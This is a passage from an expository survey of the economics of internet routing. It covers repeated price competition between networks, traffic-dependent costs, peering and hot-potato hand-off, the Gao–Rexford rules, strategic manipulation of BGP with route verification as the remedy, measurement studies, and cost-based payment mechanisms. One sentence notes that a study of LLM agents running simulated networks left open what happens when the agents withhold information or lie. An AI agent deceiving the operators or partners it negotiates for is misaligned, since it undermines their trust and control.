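Suppose the smallest cut is 1 and the game lasts ten rounds on average, so δ is 0.9. The formula gives a margin of 11. If neither network cuts, each earns 5.5 per round, or 55 in all. A network that cuts gets all the traffic in the first round and earns 10, then earns 5 in each of the remaining nine, which also comes to 55. At any higher margin, a network would gain more in the first round by cutting than it would lose afterwards.

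| Average number of rounds | Largest margin with two networks | Largest margin with five networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 26 |

Repetition therefore lets competitors keep large margins without explicit agreement. More competitors make this harder, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain from taking all the traffic.

Afergan found, surprisingly, that technical details of the protocol affect the margin. If market conditions stay the same for 100 hours on average, hourly price updates give 100 rounds and a margin of up to 101. Updates every ten hours give only ten rounds and a margin of up to 11. Faster updates can make a market less competitive because they let rivals match a price cut sooner. Shops' price-match guarantees have a similar effect, since a competitor that cuts its price is the cheapest for almost no time.

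The size of the smallest price cut also matters. Cutting $1 from a price of $100 per megabit gives up 1% of revenue, while cutting $1 from the equivalent price of $800 per megabyte gives up only 0.125%. Coarser prices therefore discourage undercutting and support larger margins. In the route game, rewards are whole numbers, and the size of the unit would have the same effect.

Afergan extends these results beyond exact price matching to other strategies in which the punishment is at most proportional to the price cut, and to networks that change their prices at different times. The networks' costs can also differ. In one example, a network with a cost of 1 faces a rival with a cost of 1.1. The lower-cost network could take the whole market by charging 1.09, but it earns far more by sharing the market at a price of 3.

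In the model, however, networks with equal prices share the traffic. BGP picks a single route for each block, and the route game breaks ties the same way every time. Afergan notes that with one destination, traffic that cannot be split and a fixed rule for ties, price equals cost in the only equilibrium, even when the game repeats. The network that loses ties earns nothing at the shared price, so a price war does not threaten it. On the three-network ring, network 2 loses ties, so it has nothing to lose by outbidding network 1. Repetition alone would therefore leave the margin at 1.

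The networks could avoid this by taking turns to win, but Afergan sets such strategies aside as implausible. Taking turns would work in principle on the five-network ring. Suppose D promises 6 in every round. In odd rounds, network 1 promises 2 and network 2 promises 1, so network 1 earns 8 and network 2 earns 5. In even rounds, they swap. Each then averages 6.5 per round, compared with 6 and 5 in the mixed equilibrium. If either breaks the pattern, both return to the mixed equilibrium permanently.

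Network 1 is most tempted in an even round, when it could match network 2's promise of 2 and earn 8 instead of 5. In later rounds it would then earn 6 each time instead of 8, 5, 8, 5 and so on. Breaking the pattern does not pay if the gain of 3 is no larger than the expected loss:

3 ≤ δ(2 − δ) / (1 − δ²)

This holds when the chance of another round is at least about 82%. Network 2 has less to gain and more to lose by breaking the pattern, so it will also keep to the pattern. Network 5 would always have a route and receive 1, but its traffic would switch sides of the ring every round. An operator who values a steady path might pay to avoid that, but the game as written has no way for network 5 to do so.

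## Adding costs that depend on traffic

Khoury and colleagues leave the cost of carrying traffic out of their game. But a distributor that gains four downstream networks has to pay for the capacity to carry their packets towards D.

### A fixed cost per network

Suppose each downstream network sends D the same amount of traffic, and carrying it costs every network along the way t. Network i's payoff becomes

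uᵢ = (rᵢ − cᵢ) + Σⱼ (rᵢ − rᵢⱼ − t)(δⱼ + 1)

As before, a distributor on a line with a reward of r compares reaching k networks with reaching one fewer. Its earnings are now k(r − f(k) − t) and (k − 1)(r − f(k − 1) − t), so the wider reach is at least as profitable when

r ≥ k f(k) − (k − 1) f(k − 1) + t

The minimum reward for K hops is therefore

f(K) = (K − 1) f(K − 1) − (K − 2) f(K − 2) + t

This is the old recurrence with t added. The effect is larger than it looks, because each minimum feeds into the next.

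| Hops to the furthest network | Carrying earns 1 | Carrying is free | Carrying costs 1 | Carrying costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 25 | 49 |

With a carrying cost of 1, D must promise 25 to reach five networks, and its bill rises by 70, from 55 to 125. Only 10 of that covers the networks' carrying costs, since network 1 carries traffic for four others, network 2 for three, and so on. The other 60 is profit. Network 1's profit rises from 34 to 84, so the carrying cost leaves the distributors better off, provided D still insists on reaching everyone. If D still promised only 11, network 1 would promise 4, the route would stop at network 4, and network 1's profit would fall to 28.

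The rewards of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 25 are the same as the minimums found earlier, when carrying is free but every indifferent network stops one hop short. A carrying cost of 1 and unhelpful tie-breaking each require a distributor's reward to be one unit higher before it extends its reach. When both apply, D needs the rewards in the last column.

The "earns 1" column describes networks that make money from traffic, as a transit provider does when its customers pay by volume. Here t is −1, and D can reach five hops with a promise of 6. The recurrence alone would allow a smaller reward for three hops, but promises still have to fall by at least 1 each time.

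Carrying costs also raise the minimum rewards on trees. On the complete binary tree, the minimum rewards for one to five hops were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a carrying cost of 1, they become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and D pays 341 for the 31 networks instead of 155. An extra hop only slightly more than doubles the number of networks on a branch, so a distributor's margin after carrying costs has to be about as large as the last increase in its promise. Adding the carrying cost to that margin makes each increase 1 larger than the one before. If every distributor has three customers, the increases stop growing at 2 per hop, and D can reach five hops with a promise of 8.

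### When the highest reward is not the best offer

Carrying costs can also depend on which neighbour a network uses. Suppose one neighbour offers 10 per network, but sending traffic that way costs 3 per network, while another offers 8 over a link that costs nothing. The first offer is worth 7 per network and the second 8, so the highest-reward rule picks the less profitable one. The proof of that rule relies on each extra unit of reward adding a unit of profit, which isn't true when costs differ between neighbours.

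The natural fix is to rank offers by net reward, the reward minus the carrying cost. Routes are still guaranteed to settle if each route costs the network the same for everyone's traffic and each network promises less than its own net reward. Net rewards then fall at every hop, so a dispute wheel cannot form.

The first condition is easy to violate because the cost of carrying a packet depends on where it enters the network. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a link to D, which promises each of them 10, but each network's link is in a different city from its users.

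| Network | Its users | Its link to D | Where its users' city has another exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Paris | Vienna | Y's network, in Paris |
| Y | Rome | Paris | Z's network, in Rome |
| Z | Vienna | Rome | X's network, in Vienna |

Carrying one network's traffic between cities costs 3. If X uses its own link to D, its net reward is 7. If Y uses its own link, it can take X's traffic in Paris and deliver it in Paris at no extra cost, so Y can promise X a reward of 9 and keep a margin of 1. X prefers this even if it loses Z as a customer, because using its own link and earning a margin of 1 on Z would bring in only 8.

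Once X routes through Y, it can no longer make Z a good offer. Z's traffic enters X's network in Vienna and now has to leave in Paris, which costs X 3. X receives 9, so it can promise Z at most 6 without a loss, and Z does better with its own link. Each network therefore wants to use its neighbour exactly when that neighbour is using its own link. This is the earlier example with no stable assignment, so the three networks keep switching forever. None of them has to promise anything at a loss, and the promises attached to each route never change. In the original game, those two conditions guaranteed that the routes settled.

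### Costs that rise with load

Links fill up, so each additional customer may cost more to carry than the one before. Suppose a distributor pays n² in total to carry the traffic of n downstream networks and earns a margin of 5 on each before that cost. Its profit is 4 with one network, 6 with two or three, and 4 with four, so it would rather not have the fourth.

The contract gives a network only crude control over how much traffic it attracts. Suppose a network receives 10 for each network it carries, and its only customer has nine end points behind it. If it promises 2, it attracts all ten networks at a margin of 8 each, but carrying them costs 100, so it loses 20. If it promises 1, it attracts only the direct customer and makes a profit of 8. Carrying four networks at a margin of 8 would make a profit of 16, but the network cannot ask for exactly four. It therefore promises 1, which leaves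 the nine end points without a route.

On a line, the recurrence works as before, except that the added term is the cost of the last customer instead of t. The minimum rewards for one to five hops become 1, 2, 6, 19 and 65.

Rising costs can reduce competition, though. On the five-network ring, networks 1 and 2 had no pure equilibrium when D promised 6, because network 2 could gain by outbidding network 1 for network 5. If carrying n networks costs n², network 2 earns 4 from its existing customer alone and only 2 if it promises 3 and carries both customers. It therefore doesn't compete for network 5. Network 1 promises 2, network 2 promises 1, and every network has a route. Outbidding is profitable only if D promises more than 8.

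A network's preference between routes can also change with its load. Suppose a network can take an offer of 10 over a link that costs n², where n now includes the network itself, or an offer of 8 over a link that costs nothing. With no customers, it prefers the first link, which gives it 9 rather than 8. With two customers, the first link costs 9, so it prefers the second. If the network always promises one less than it receives, moving to the second link cuts its promise from 9 to 7, and customers with another offer of 8 leave. It then returns to the first link, raises its promise and wins them back. The network could avoid this cycle by staying on the first link and selling to nobody. The stable paths problem cannot represent a preference that changes with the number of customers, because it gives each network a fixed ranking of paths.

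Another option is to pay for more capacity. *Content and Access Networks Synergies* (2025) models content companies that invest in the access networks their users connect through. This extra capacity also helps rival content companies, so it is close to a public good, whereas a direct link or a private delivery network mainly benefits the company that pays for it. D faces a similar problem if it pays a distributor to expand, because other destinations can use the same links.

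### Handing traffic over early

The costs in the example with X, Y and Z came from geography, which matters a great deal between peers. Suppose M and N both span a country and connect on both coasts, and M has traffic in the west for one of N's customers in the east. M can hand the traffic over in the west and let N carry it across the country (hot-potato routing), or carry it across itself and hand it over in the east (cold-potato routing). Under settlement-free peering, M saves money by handing it over in the west.

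Suppose each network has one unit of traffic to send across the country, and carrying a unit that far costs 1. If both hand over early, each carries the other's traffic and pays 1. If M alone hands over late, it carries traffic in both directions and pays 2, while N pays nothing. An operator made the same point in a message to NANOG (1996), the North American network operators' mailing list, about the "odd man out" who carries traffic further than everyone else.

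In that example, early hand-off only changes which network carries the traffic over each part of the route. It can also send traffic away from its destination. Suppose the destination is 100 km east of where the traffic starts, and the two networks connect both at the destination and 99 km west of the start. The western link is nearer, so M carries the traffic 99 km west, and N then has to carry it 199 km east to the destination. The traffic travels 298 km in total instead of 100 km.

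This is almost the worst case. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2003), in *Routing and Peering in a Competitive Internet*, proved that when costs are proportional to traffic, the two networks' total cost under early hand-off is at most three times the minimum. In the example, M would stop using the western link if it were more than 100 km away, which limits the total to 300 km.

The sender and receiver generally disagree about where to connect. Johari and Tsitsiklis found that evenly spaced links suit both networks if they run side by side along a line and traffic is simple enough, but finding the best locations for even one network is NP-complete in general. Charging for traffic does not reliably fix the problem, because when the networks set prices for each other's traffic, there is no general limit on how inefficient the result can be.

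Corbo and Petermann, in *Selfish Peering and Routing in the Internet*, modeled the choice of links between two networks as a game. Each network pays for the traffic that passes through or ends at its nodes, and for every link to the other network. Both networks must agree to add a link, but either can remove one. The simulations used two identical networks of 100 nodes. When only one network sent traffic, the two almost always ended up with a single link, presumably because extra links mainly help the sender. When traffic was equal in both directions, the number of links rose as links became cheaper relative to traffic. Early results on smaller networks suggested that unequal traffic leaves very few stable arrangements and rules out the more efficient ones. An imbalance in traffic seemed to matter more than a difference in size.

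All this assumes that M stops caring about its packets once N has them. But if M's customers complain about slow connections, M has a reason to care about congestion on N's links too. In *Can “Bill-and-Keep” Peering Be Mutually Beneficial?*, Shrimali and Kumar give each network a cost for its own traffic wherever that traffic travels, and the cost per unit rises with load. In equilibrium, each network then hands over some of its traffic early and the rest late.

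For example, suppose the cost per unit of traffic on M's internal link equals the link's load, and the cost per unit on N's equals three times its load. If each network sends one unit and hands it over early, M's traffic crosses N's link at a cost of 3, while N's traffic crosses M's link at a cost of 1. In equilibrium, both send three quarters of their traffic over M's link and one quarter over N's. Each network's traffic then has a cost of 1.5, so the total falls from 4 to 3, but N is worse off. Shrimali and Kumar prove that the two networks cannot both be worse off than under early hand-off. In one of their examples, both gain slightly, but introducing prices for each other's traffic eliminates the gain.

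Payments between peers could also be based on the difference in their costs. *Towards Equitable Peering* (2023) calculates a fee that would equalise the costs of an internet provider and a transit network that delivers video to the provider's users. If the transit network hands all the video over early, it pays the provider. The payment shrinks as the transit network carries more of the video close to the users, and the provider pays instead once the transit network's long-distance costs exceed its own. Rewards in the route game, by contrast, do not depend on where traffic enters.

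### Agreements between peers

Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures*, start from traffic and work out which agreements are worth making. A network's utility is its profit:

U = (charges to customers) − (charges from providers) − i(F)

Here F is all the traffic through the network, and i(F) is the internal cost of carrying it, which rises with F. The charge on a link with traffic f is

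p(f) = αf^β

where α and β can differ from link to link. If β is 0, the customer pays a flat fee of α. If β is 1, it pays α per unit, and if β is above 1, the price per unit rises with volume. Peers pay each other nothing.

The value of an agreement to a network is its profit with the agreement minus its profit without it. Suppose M sends 10 units of traffic to N through a provider that charges 2 per unit. Peering directly with N would save M 20. But the new link is faster and attracts another 15 units from M's customers, each of which costs M 2 to carry. Whether M benefits depends on how it charges those customers. It loses 10 overall if they pay a flat fee and gains 35 if they pay 3 per unit.

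Without cash payments, an agreement is viable only if neither side loses. With cash, the two values need only add up to at least zero. If M loses 10 and N gains 16, N can pay M 13, which leaves each with a gain of 3. Scherrer and colleagues use this equal split, which is the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who can transfer money freely.

They are mainly interested in agreements that BGP networks normally avoid. M could let N use M's provider, and N could let M use N's provider in return. Each saves on its own traffic but has to pay its provider for the other's. In BGP, exchanging routes this way can cause the same kind of endless switching as in the example of X, Y and Z. The agreements are safer in a path-aware network, where the sender chooses a path from those the networks permit and writes it into each packet. A network in the middle cannot send the packet somewhere else.

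The two sides can keep such an agreement profitable by capping the traffic each sends through the other, or by settling the difference in cash. Caps are more predictable, but a cash payment can make an agreement profitable for both sides when no caps would. The payment depends on a traffic forecast, so a bad forecast can leave one side with a loss.

Each side also has a reason to understate its gain. If N claimed to gain only 12 in the example, it would pay 11 instead of 13. If both sides do this, they may abandon a worthwhile agreement. Scherrer and colleagues designed a bargaining procedure in which each side chooses from a limited menu of claims, and the agreement goes ahead only if the chosen claims add up to at least zero. In their tests, menus of around 50 randomly generated claims could keep the loss from dishonesty to about 10% of their measure of bargaining success. The sides ended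 up using only four of the claims.

To estimate the benefits, they took a map of the internet's commercial relationships and generated every such agreement between peers. In a sample of 500 networks, each network gained an average of 22,891 new paths through just one other network, and could reach an average of 2,181 more networks this way. About half the pairs of networks they examined gained a geographically shorter path than any they had before, and 35% gained one with higher estimated bandwidth. These figures are best read as an upper limit, because they include every possible agreement, profitable or not. Still, a network's single best agreement typically brought several thousand new paths.

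Networks might also negotiate without a fixed procedure. In *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026) put large language model agents in charge of simulated networks. They told one agent which networks were its customers and peers, and asked it to maximise revenue and provide reliable transit. The agents exchanged messages in ordinary language, and most of the models found the causes of faults that no single network could see. Other case studies cover load balancing and financial goals. Pereira and colleagues leave open what happens when agents withhold information or lie, which is also the difficulty in bargaining over traffic costs.

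### Competing for traffic

In the route game, the number of networks is fixed, so competition mostly moves money from one network to another. When traffic is flexible, a better route can attract traffic that would not otherwise exist. Scherrer, Tabaeiaghdaei and Perrig (2023), in *Quality Competition Among Internet Service Providers*, model networks that invest in features such as bandwidth or clean energy. Profit is

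(traffic) × (revenue per unit − cost per unit) − (fixed cost)

and both kinds of cost rise with quality. They assume that revenue per unit at least covers the lowest possible cost per unit, since otherwise attracting traffic would always lose money.

If the available paths have values v₁, v₂ and so on, path 1 attracts a share of the possible traffic equal to v₁ / (1 + v₁ + v₂ + …). The 1 in the denominator accounts for traffic that is never sent because no path is good enough. Networks on the same path face a prisoner's dilemma, because each benefits from the others' investments and would rather leave the spending to them. Competition from other paths can raise or lower both quality and profits, depending on the network and its costs. In simulations based on real data, increasing the number of paths to each destination from one to five raised feature levels by at least 50% and increased profits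 for 75% of the networks. The model takes the available paths as given, so it leaves out the decision to advertise a route.

### How many prices a network needs

A transit provider carries some traffic across a city and some across an ocean, so a single price overcharges for one and undercharges for the other. Valancius, Lumezanu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Tiered Pricing in the Internet Transit Market*, asked how many prices a provider needs. Its profit is

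Π = Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ) Qᵢ

where pᵢ, cᵢ and Qᵢ are the price, unit cost and volume of traffic flow i. In one of their two models of demand, customers send less on a flow as its price rises:

Qᵢ = (vᵢ / pᵢ)^α

Here vᵢ is how much customers value the flow, and α > 1 measures how sensitive they are to price. The most profitable price is αcᵢ / (α − 1).

If two flows have v = 1 and α = 2, and carrying them costs the provider $1 and $2 per unit, the best separate prices are $2 and $4, which yield profits of 25 cents and 12.5 cents. The best single price is $3, which yields 33.3 cents in total, so separate prices raise profit by 12.5%. Customers gain in the same proportion because they send more of the cheap traffic and less of the expensive traffic.

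In the other model, logit demand, customers can switch between destinations, so the price of one flow affects the others. Valancius and colleagues combined each demand model with four alternative assumptions about cost: that it rises in proportion to distance, that it rises more slowly than distance, that it depends on the region, or that it depends on whether the traffic goes to a customer or a peer. They applied the combinations to a day of traffic in late 2009 from a European transit provider, a content delivery network and an American research network.

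Three or four prices captured 90 to 95% of the profit available from pricing every flow separately, as long as the provider grouped its traffic well. Grouping flows by their potential profit, which depends on both demand and cost, worked almost as well as trying every combination. The provider's true costs were unknown and had to be inferred by assuming that the provider was already charging the best single price. The result is therefore a better guide to how quickly the benefit of extra prices diminishes than to how much money a provider would make.

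A second price could help the route game too. On the earlier uneven tree, reaching the last network raised D's bill to 10,712. Suppose contracts could set a separate rate for networks more than three hops from D. If D promised 4, network 1 could promise network 2 a rate of 2 for the nearer networks and 3 for the last one. Network 2 could then promise 1 for the nearer networks and 2 for the last one, and the end point next to the last network could promise it a rate of 1. Every distributor would gain from the extra sale, and D would pay 412. But like the halving rule, a separate rate would give networks a reason to exaggerate distances.

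## Adding routing policies that are not about price

Networks often choose routes for reasons that rewards don't capture. A university may want its research data to travel over a dedicated research network, and an operator may avoid a path that is congested or that crosses a particular country. In BGP, operators express such choices through local preference, a number they assign to each route they receive. A router picks the route with the highest local preference and compares path lengths only to break ties. Operators can set these numbers however they like and usually keep them secret.

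Adding preferences that are not about price to the reward game can bring back the endless switching that falling rewards prevented. In the earlier example, D promised 10 to each of X, Y and Z, and all three used their own links because a neighbour could promise at most 9. But suppose the path through Y's link is faster, and X values the extra speed at 2. X then values that path at 11 and prefers it to its own link. If Y is routing through Z, the path is no longer faster and Y can promise X only 8, so X returns to its own link. If Y has the same preference for Z's link, and Z for X's, the three networks have no stable assignment of routes. A larger promise from D would not help, because it would raise the value of both paths equally.

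### The Gao–Rexford rules

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, showed that networks can have a wide range of preferences and still settle on stable routes if they follow three rules based on business relationships. First, a network ranks routes learned from customers above all others. Second, it advertises those routes to all its neighbors, but advertises routes learned from peers and providers only to its customers. Third, no network may be its own provider, even through a chain of other providers.

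All three rules make commercial sense. The preference and export rules follow from who pays whom for traffic. Networks usually buy transit from larger networks, so a national provider is unlikely to be a customer of a city network. Many later versions also rank peer routes above provider routes. The original rules don't require this, and routes still settle without it.

The proof goes through the networks in two passes. The first pass handles every customer before its providers, which is possible because the hierarchy has no cycles. When the pass reaches a network, its customers have already settled on any customer routes they can get, so the network can choose the best one they offer. It keeps that route because it prefers customer routes to all others, and because a customer that later finds a peer or provider route will not advertise it to its provider.

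The second pass covers the networks that have no customer route, and takes providers before their customers. When a network's turn comes, its providers have already settled, and its peers either settled on customer routes in the first pass or have no route they may advertise to it, so it too can make a final choice. Gao and Rexford show that the networks reach the same result in whatever order they actually act. This remains true when links fail, because removing a link cannot break any of the rules.

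The rules exclude the preferences of X, Y and Z. If D is a customer of all three, X can prefer the path through Y to its own link to D only if Y is also X's customer. By the same reasoning, Z must be Y's customer and X must be Z's, so each would be its own indirect provider. Checking for such a cycle is quick, unlike checking whether a full set of preferences has a stable assignment, and requires only a list of who buys transit from whom.

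Some operators want to treat customer and peer routes equally to spread traffic over both. Gao and Rexford prove that this is safe under a stricter condition on the hierarchy. Networks connected by peering links form a group, and no group may be its own provider, directly or indirectly. In their example of a failure, a network peers with its provider's provider. The routes never settle because the network ranks that peer's route equal to a customer route and picks whichever is shorter.

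### A hierarchy with two large peers

Suppose P and Q are large networks that peer with each other. A and D buy transit from P, C buys it from Q, and B buys it from both. The export rule determines which networks can advertise routes to D's addresses, and to which neighbors.

| Advertisement | Where the sender learned the route | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| P to A, B and Q | its customer, D | yes |
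| Q to B and C | its peer, P | yes |
| B to Q | its provider, P | no |
| B to P | its provider, Q | no |

All five networks can get a route if D promises P a reward of 3. P promises 1 each to A and B and 2 to Q, and Q promises 1 to C.

If the link between P and Q fails, Q and C lose their routes, even though a physical path through B remains. As long as B follows the export rule, it will not advertise P's route to Q, however large a reward D promises.

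B might break the rule if the reward covered its costs. Suppose the customer on a transit link pays 3 for each network whose traffic to D crosses that link. If Q and C reached D through B, B would pay Q for delivering their traffic and P for carrying it onwards, or 6 per network. B would also have to promise Q at least 2, so that Q could promise 1 to C. If B receives a reward of r, it earns 2(r − 2 − 6) by reaching both networks and r − 1 − 6 by promising Q only 1 and reaching Q alone. Reaching both is at least as profitable when r is 9 or more. In general, B needs a reward of at least 3 + 2t, where t is the transit charge per network on each link, so 3 would be enough if transit were free.

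P must receive at least 10 to promise B 9. P is willing to do so at 10 because D and B both pay P for the extra traffic. The table compares D's options, excluding its transit charges.

| Situation | D's promise | Networks reached | D's total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between P and Q works | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| The link fails and B follows the rule | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The link fails and B breaks the rule | 10 | 5 | 50 |
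| The link fails and D also buys transit from Q | 2 | 5 | 10 |

D would therefore do better to connect to Q itself, unless the new connection cost more than 40. The figure of 50 also assumes, optimistically, that B's links have room for another large network's traffic. Some breaches would be cheaper. For example, if B also peered with C, the rule would forbid B to advertise P's route to C, but B would pay only P for C's traffic, so a reward of 4 would cover B's costs.

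Transit charges can also partly explain the preference rule. If B advertised the route while the link between P and Q was working, Q would earn 3 per network from B and nothing from P, so a promise of 6 from B would be worth as much to Q as a promise of 9 from P. But transit charges can't fully explain the rule, because under it Q would choose B's route however much P promised.

### Games in which networks value whole routes

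Levin and colleagues leave payments out of their game. Each network i places a value vᵢ(R) on every route R to D, and can base that value on anything, including speed, business relationships and the countries along the way. In the one-round version introduced earlier, each network chooses a neighbour once, knowing the others' preferences.

The convergence version is closer to BGP. It has infinitely many rounds, and a scheduler decides which networks act in each round and how long messages take to arrive, but it cannot exclude any network forever. A network that acts reads its messages, chooses a neighbour, and can tell its neighbours anything about its own route. Its payoff is the value of the route its traffic ends up following, or zero if that route never settles. Following BGP here means always choosing the best route on offer and advertising it truthfully.

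Networks in this version know only their own preferences and who their neighbours are, which is much less than they know in the reward game. Levin and colleagues ask whether following BGP is a network's best response when every other network follows it, regardless of the others' preferences and the timing of messages. If so, following BGP is an ex-post Nash equilibrium.

Unmodified BGP fails this test, even under the Gao–Rexford rules. *The Strategic Justification for BGP* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2007) gives an example with networks 1, 2 and M.

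| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | through 2 to D | directly to D |
| 2 | through M to D | directly to D |
| M | through 1 to D | through 1 and then 2 to D |

M has no link to D, so network 2 uses its own link, network 1 goes through network 2, and M gets its second choice. But if M falsely tells network 2 that it has a link to D, network 2 switches to M, network 1 falls back on its own link, and M gets its first choice. Network 2's traffic actually goes through M and then network 1, a route network 2 did not want.

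The remedy is route verification, which requires a network to prove that any route it advertises is available to it. For example, every network on a path could add a cryptographic signature. Network 2 would then ignore M's claim. Levin and colleagues prove that with route verification and no dispute wheel, following BGP is an ex-post Nash equilibrium. The Gao–Rexford rules exclude dispute wheels. A network can still hide routes, misrepresent its preferences or tell its neighbours different things, but none of this will get it a better route.

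The proof compares the routes under honest BGP with the routes after a supposedly successful manipulation. The manipulator's better route was not available under honest BGP, so some other network on it must have changed its choice. The changed network closest to D could have used its new route under honest BGP, so it must prefer its old one. It must have lost the old route because a network further along that route also changed. Tracing these changes eventually leads back to a network already visited, and these networks' preferences form a dispute wheel. Verification prevents a false advertisement from adding a nonexistent route to this chain.

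The result extends to groups of networks. No group can get one member a better route without giving another member a worse one. The extension requires stronger verification, because dishonest neighbours could use one another's signatures.

Verification might also help to enforce the export rule. Levin and colleagues propose a modified protocol in which a network rejects any route from a customer or peer unless the sender proves that it is a customer route. They conclude that networks would then follow the export rule out of self-interest, so there is no need to assume it. In the hierarchy above, Q would reject B's advertisement of P's route. But after the link between P and Q failed, rejecting it would leave Q with no route, so Q would have a good reason to make an exception.

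BGP does not settle on routes for every set of network preferences, so it avoids a limitation of protocols that do. Levin and colleagues show that if such a protocol has at least three possible outcomes and no network can gain by manipulating it, then one particular network always gets its favourite route. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which establishes the same thing for elections with three or more candidates.

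Honest behaviour can also leave the networks' total value far below the maximum. This is true even without a dispute wheel, when any change of routes that makes one network better off makes another worse off. With n networks, finding the network that values some route most and giving it that route guarantees 1/n of the maximum. Levin and colleagues prove that guaranteeing substantially more can require communication that grows exponentially with n, even under the Gao–Rexford rules.

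### What each game leaves out

Unlike the reward game, the convergence game covers preferences of any kind, private information, delayed messages and lies. But a network's payoff in the convergence game depends only on where its own traffic goes. On the five-network line, network 4 gets the same payoff whether or not it advertises its route to D to network 5, so following BGP and not advertising the route are both best responses.

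The convergence game therefore gives networks no reason to spend money on spreading a route, whereas the reward game does and also determines how far the route travels, what each network promises and who makes the profit. The two results cannot simply be combined, because networks in the reward game earn money from the customers they attract. This income can give them a motive that the convergence game does not include for advertising routes falsely.

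### How well the rules predict real routes

Researchers still simulate the internet with these rules. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026), a security study, ranks customer routes first, then peer routes, then provider routes. It breaks ties by path length and then at random.

Most operators say they follow the preference rule. For *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg collected 97 responses from operators in 2011. Of the 76 transit providers that answered both relevant questions, 68% followed the preference and export rules and another 19% followed only the preference rule. One operator preferred customer routes "because they pay us". Reasons for breaking the export rule included mutual backup and giving neighbours good paths to content servers. The survey may overstate these breaches, because some operators took "peer" to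 mean any neighbour. It also underrepresents networks at the edge, which made up 12% of the respondents but about 85% of all networks.

The survey suggests that some operators judge whole routes, as players do in the game by Levin and colleagues. Of the 88 who answered, 34 said their local preference did not depend only on the neighbour offering the route, although at least one of them had misunderstood the question. About three quarters had routers that favoured the oldest of otherwise equal routes, so their choices also depended on history.

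Gill and colleagues also asked operators how they would use verified paths if they had them. 9% would put verification ahead of everything else, 21% would consider it just after local preference, and 40% would place it below path length. The theorem on honest BGP requires networks to ignore unverified routes altogether, which is much stricter than what most of these operators said they would do.

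Measured paths match the rules less often than the survey suggests. In *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (2015), Anwar, Niaz and colleagues traced 28,051 paths from 633 networks to servers of 14 large content providers. They found that 64.7% of decisions were as expected, meaning that the network chose the best available type of relationship and the shortest path of that type. The share rose to between 75.7% and 85.7% once they allowed for networks with the same owner, more complex contracts and destinations that advertised different blocks to different neighbours. The range depends on how readily they assumed that a missing advertisement was deliberate.

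Anwar and colleagues also ran an experiment to see which routes networks would choose if they lost their preferred ones. They advertised a block of addresses, saw which neighbour a network used to reach it, and then added that neighbour's number to the advertised path. The neighbour's loop check made it discard the route, so the network had to choose another. Of 360 networks, 310 chose routes in an order consistent with both relationships and path length, and another 29 in an order consistent with relationships alone. Together these are 94% of the sample, but it probably over-represented academic and research networks.

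A preference for domestic paths could account for more than 40% of the unexpected decisions in which traffic stayed within one country despite an apparently better path through a foreign network. The share ranged from 11% in North America to 67% in South America. Political concerns, speed or cost might explain this preference, but the measurements cannot distinguish between them.

The most direct evidence comes from local preference values. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2003 study that had found over 99% agreement with the order of customer, peer and provider. The repeat found 83% agreement on average across ten networks, and only 59% for peer routes. The ten networks ranged from 39% to 99%, with a median of 91%, so two low scores account for much of the decline. Published policies from another 32 networks agreed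 more closely with the order, 26 of them completely, but routers may not follow what operators publish.

The 17% of routes outside the 83% figure do not necessarily threaten stability. Swisscom scored 44% mainly because it gave peers and providers the same local preference, which the original Gao–Rexford rules allow. Comcast treated customers and peers equally, which is safe if peering respects the hierarchy. That condition may matter more now that peering is so common. Kastanakis and colleagues report that peering links grew from 19% of known links in 2003 to 69% in 2023.

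A provider can also follow the preference rule and still reach its own customer through a peer, because the customer may not have advertised the block to it. Customers with several providers withhold advertisements from some of them to control where their traffic arrives. Swisscom reached 69% of its direct and indirect customers' blocks through peers or providers, and AT&T reached 28% that way. A simulation that assumes every customer advertises every block to all its providers would get many of these routes wrong.

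The rules also leave a network free to choose among its providers. Luckie, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *R&E Routing Policy*, studied this choice at universities and other institutions that can use either a research network or a commercial one. They advertised one address block over both, made each path look longer or shorter in nine steps, and recorded which network carried the replies. Their June 2025 results cover 12,077 blocks belonging to 2,578 networks. Replies from 81% of these blocks always used the research network and 7% always used the commercial one, so path length made no difference for about 88%. Another 9% switched to the research network once its path became short enough. At least 32 of the 33 inferences they could check were correct.

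## Arranging payments and preventing false claims

Levin and colleagues showed that BGP can produce honest behaviour without payments, but their result does not cover the reward game, where a network earns money from its customers and might profit by inventing fake ones.

Another approach is to design the payments so that networks earn the most by being honest. In *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, by Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, each network declares what it costs to carry a packet, and a formula sets its payment.

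| | Reward game | Lowest-cost mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What earns money | spreading a route | carrying packets |
| Who sets the price | each network, for its neighbours | a formula |
| Who pays | D pays its neighbours, and they pay theirs | a central payer |
| What a network reports | how many networks are downstream | its cost per packet |

### Payments computed from declared costs

In the lowest-cost mechanism, each packet that a network carries for others costs it a fixed amount, which only that network knows. The aim is to send every packet along the path with the lowest total cost. For each packet, a network on that path receives

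p = c + (L₋ − L)

Here c is the network's declared cost, L is the declared cost of the whole path, and L₋ is the cost of the cheapest path that avoids the network. Networks off the path receive nothing.

Suppose S can send a packet to D along three paths. One goes through B and then C, which have costs of 2 and 1. Another goes through A, at a cost of 5, and the third goes through E, at a cost of 8. The cheapest path costs 3, and the cheapest path that avoids either B or C costs 5.

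| Network | Declared cost | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 + (5 − 3) = 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 + (5 − 3) = 3 | 2 |
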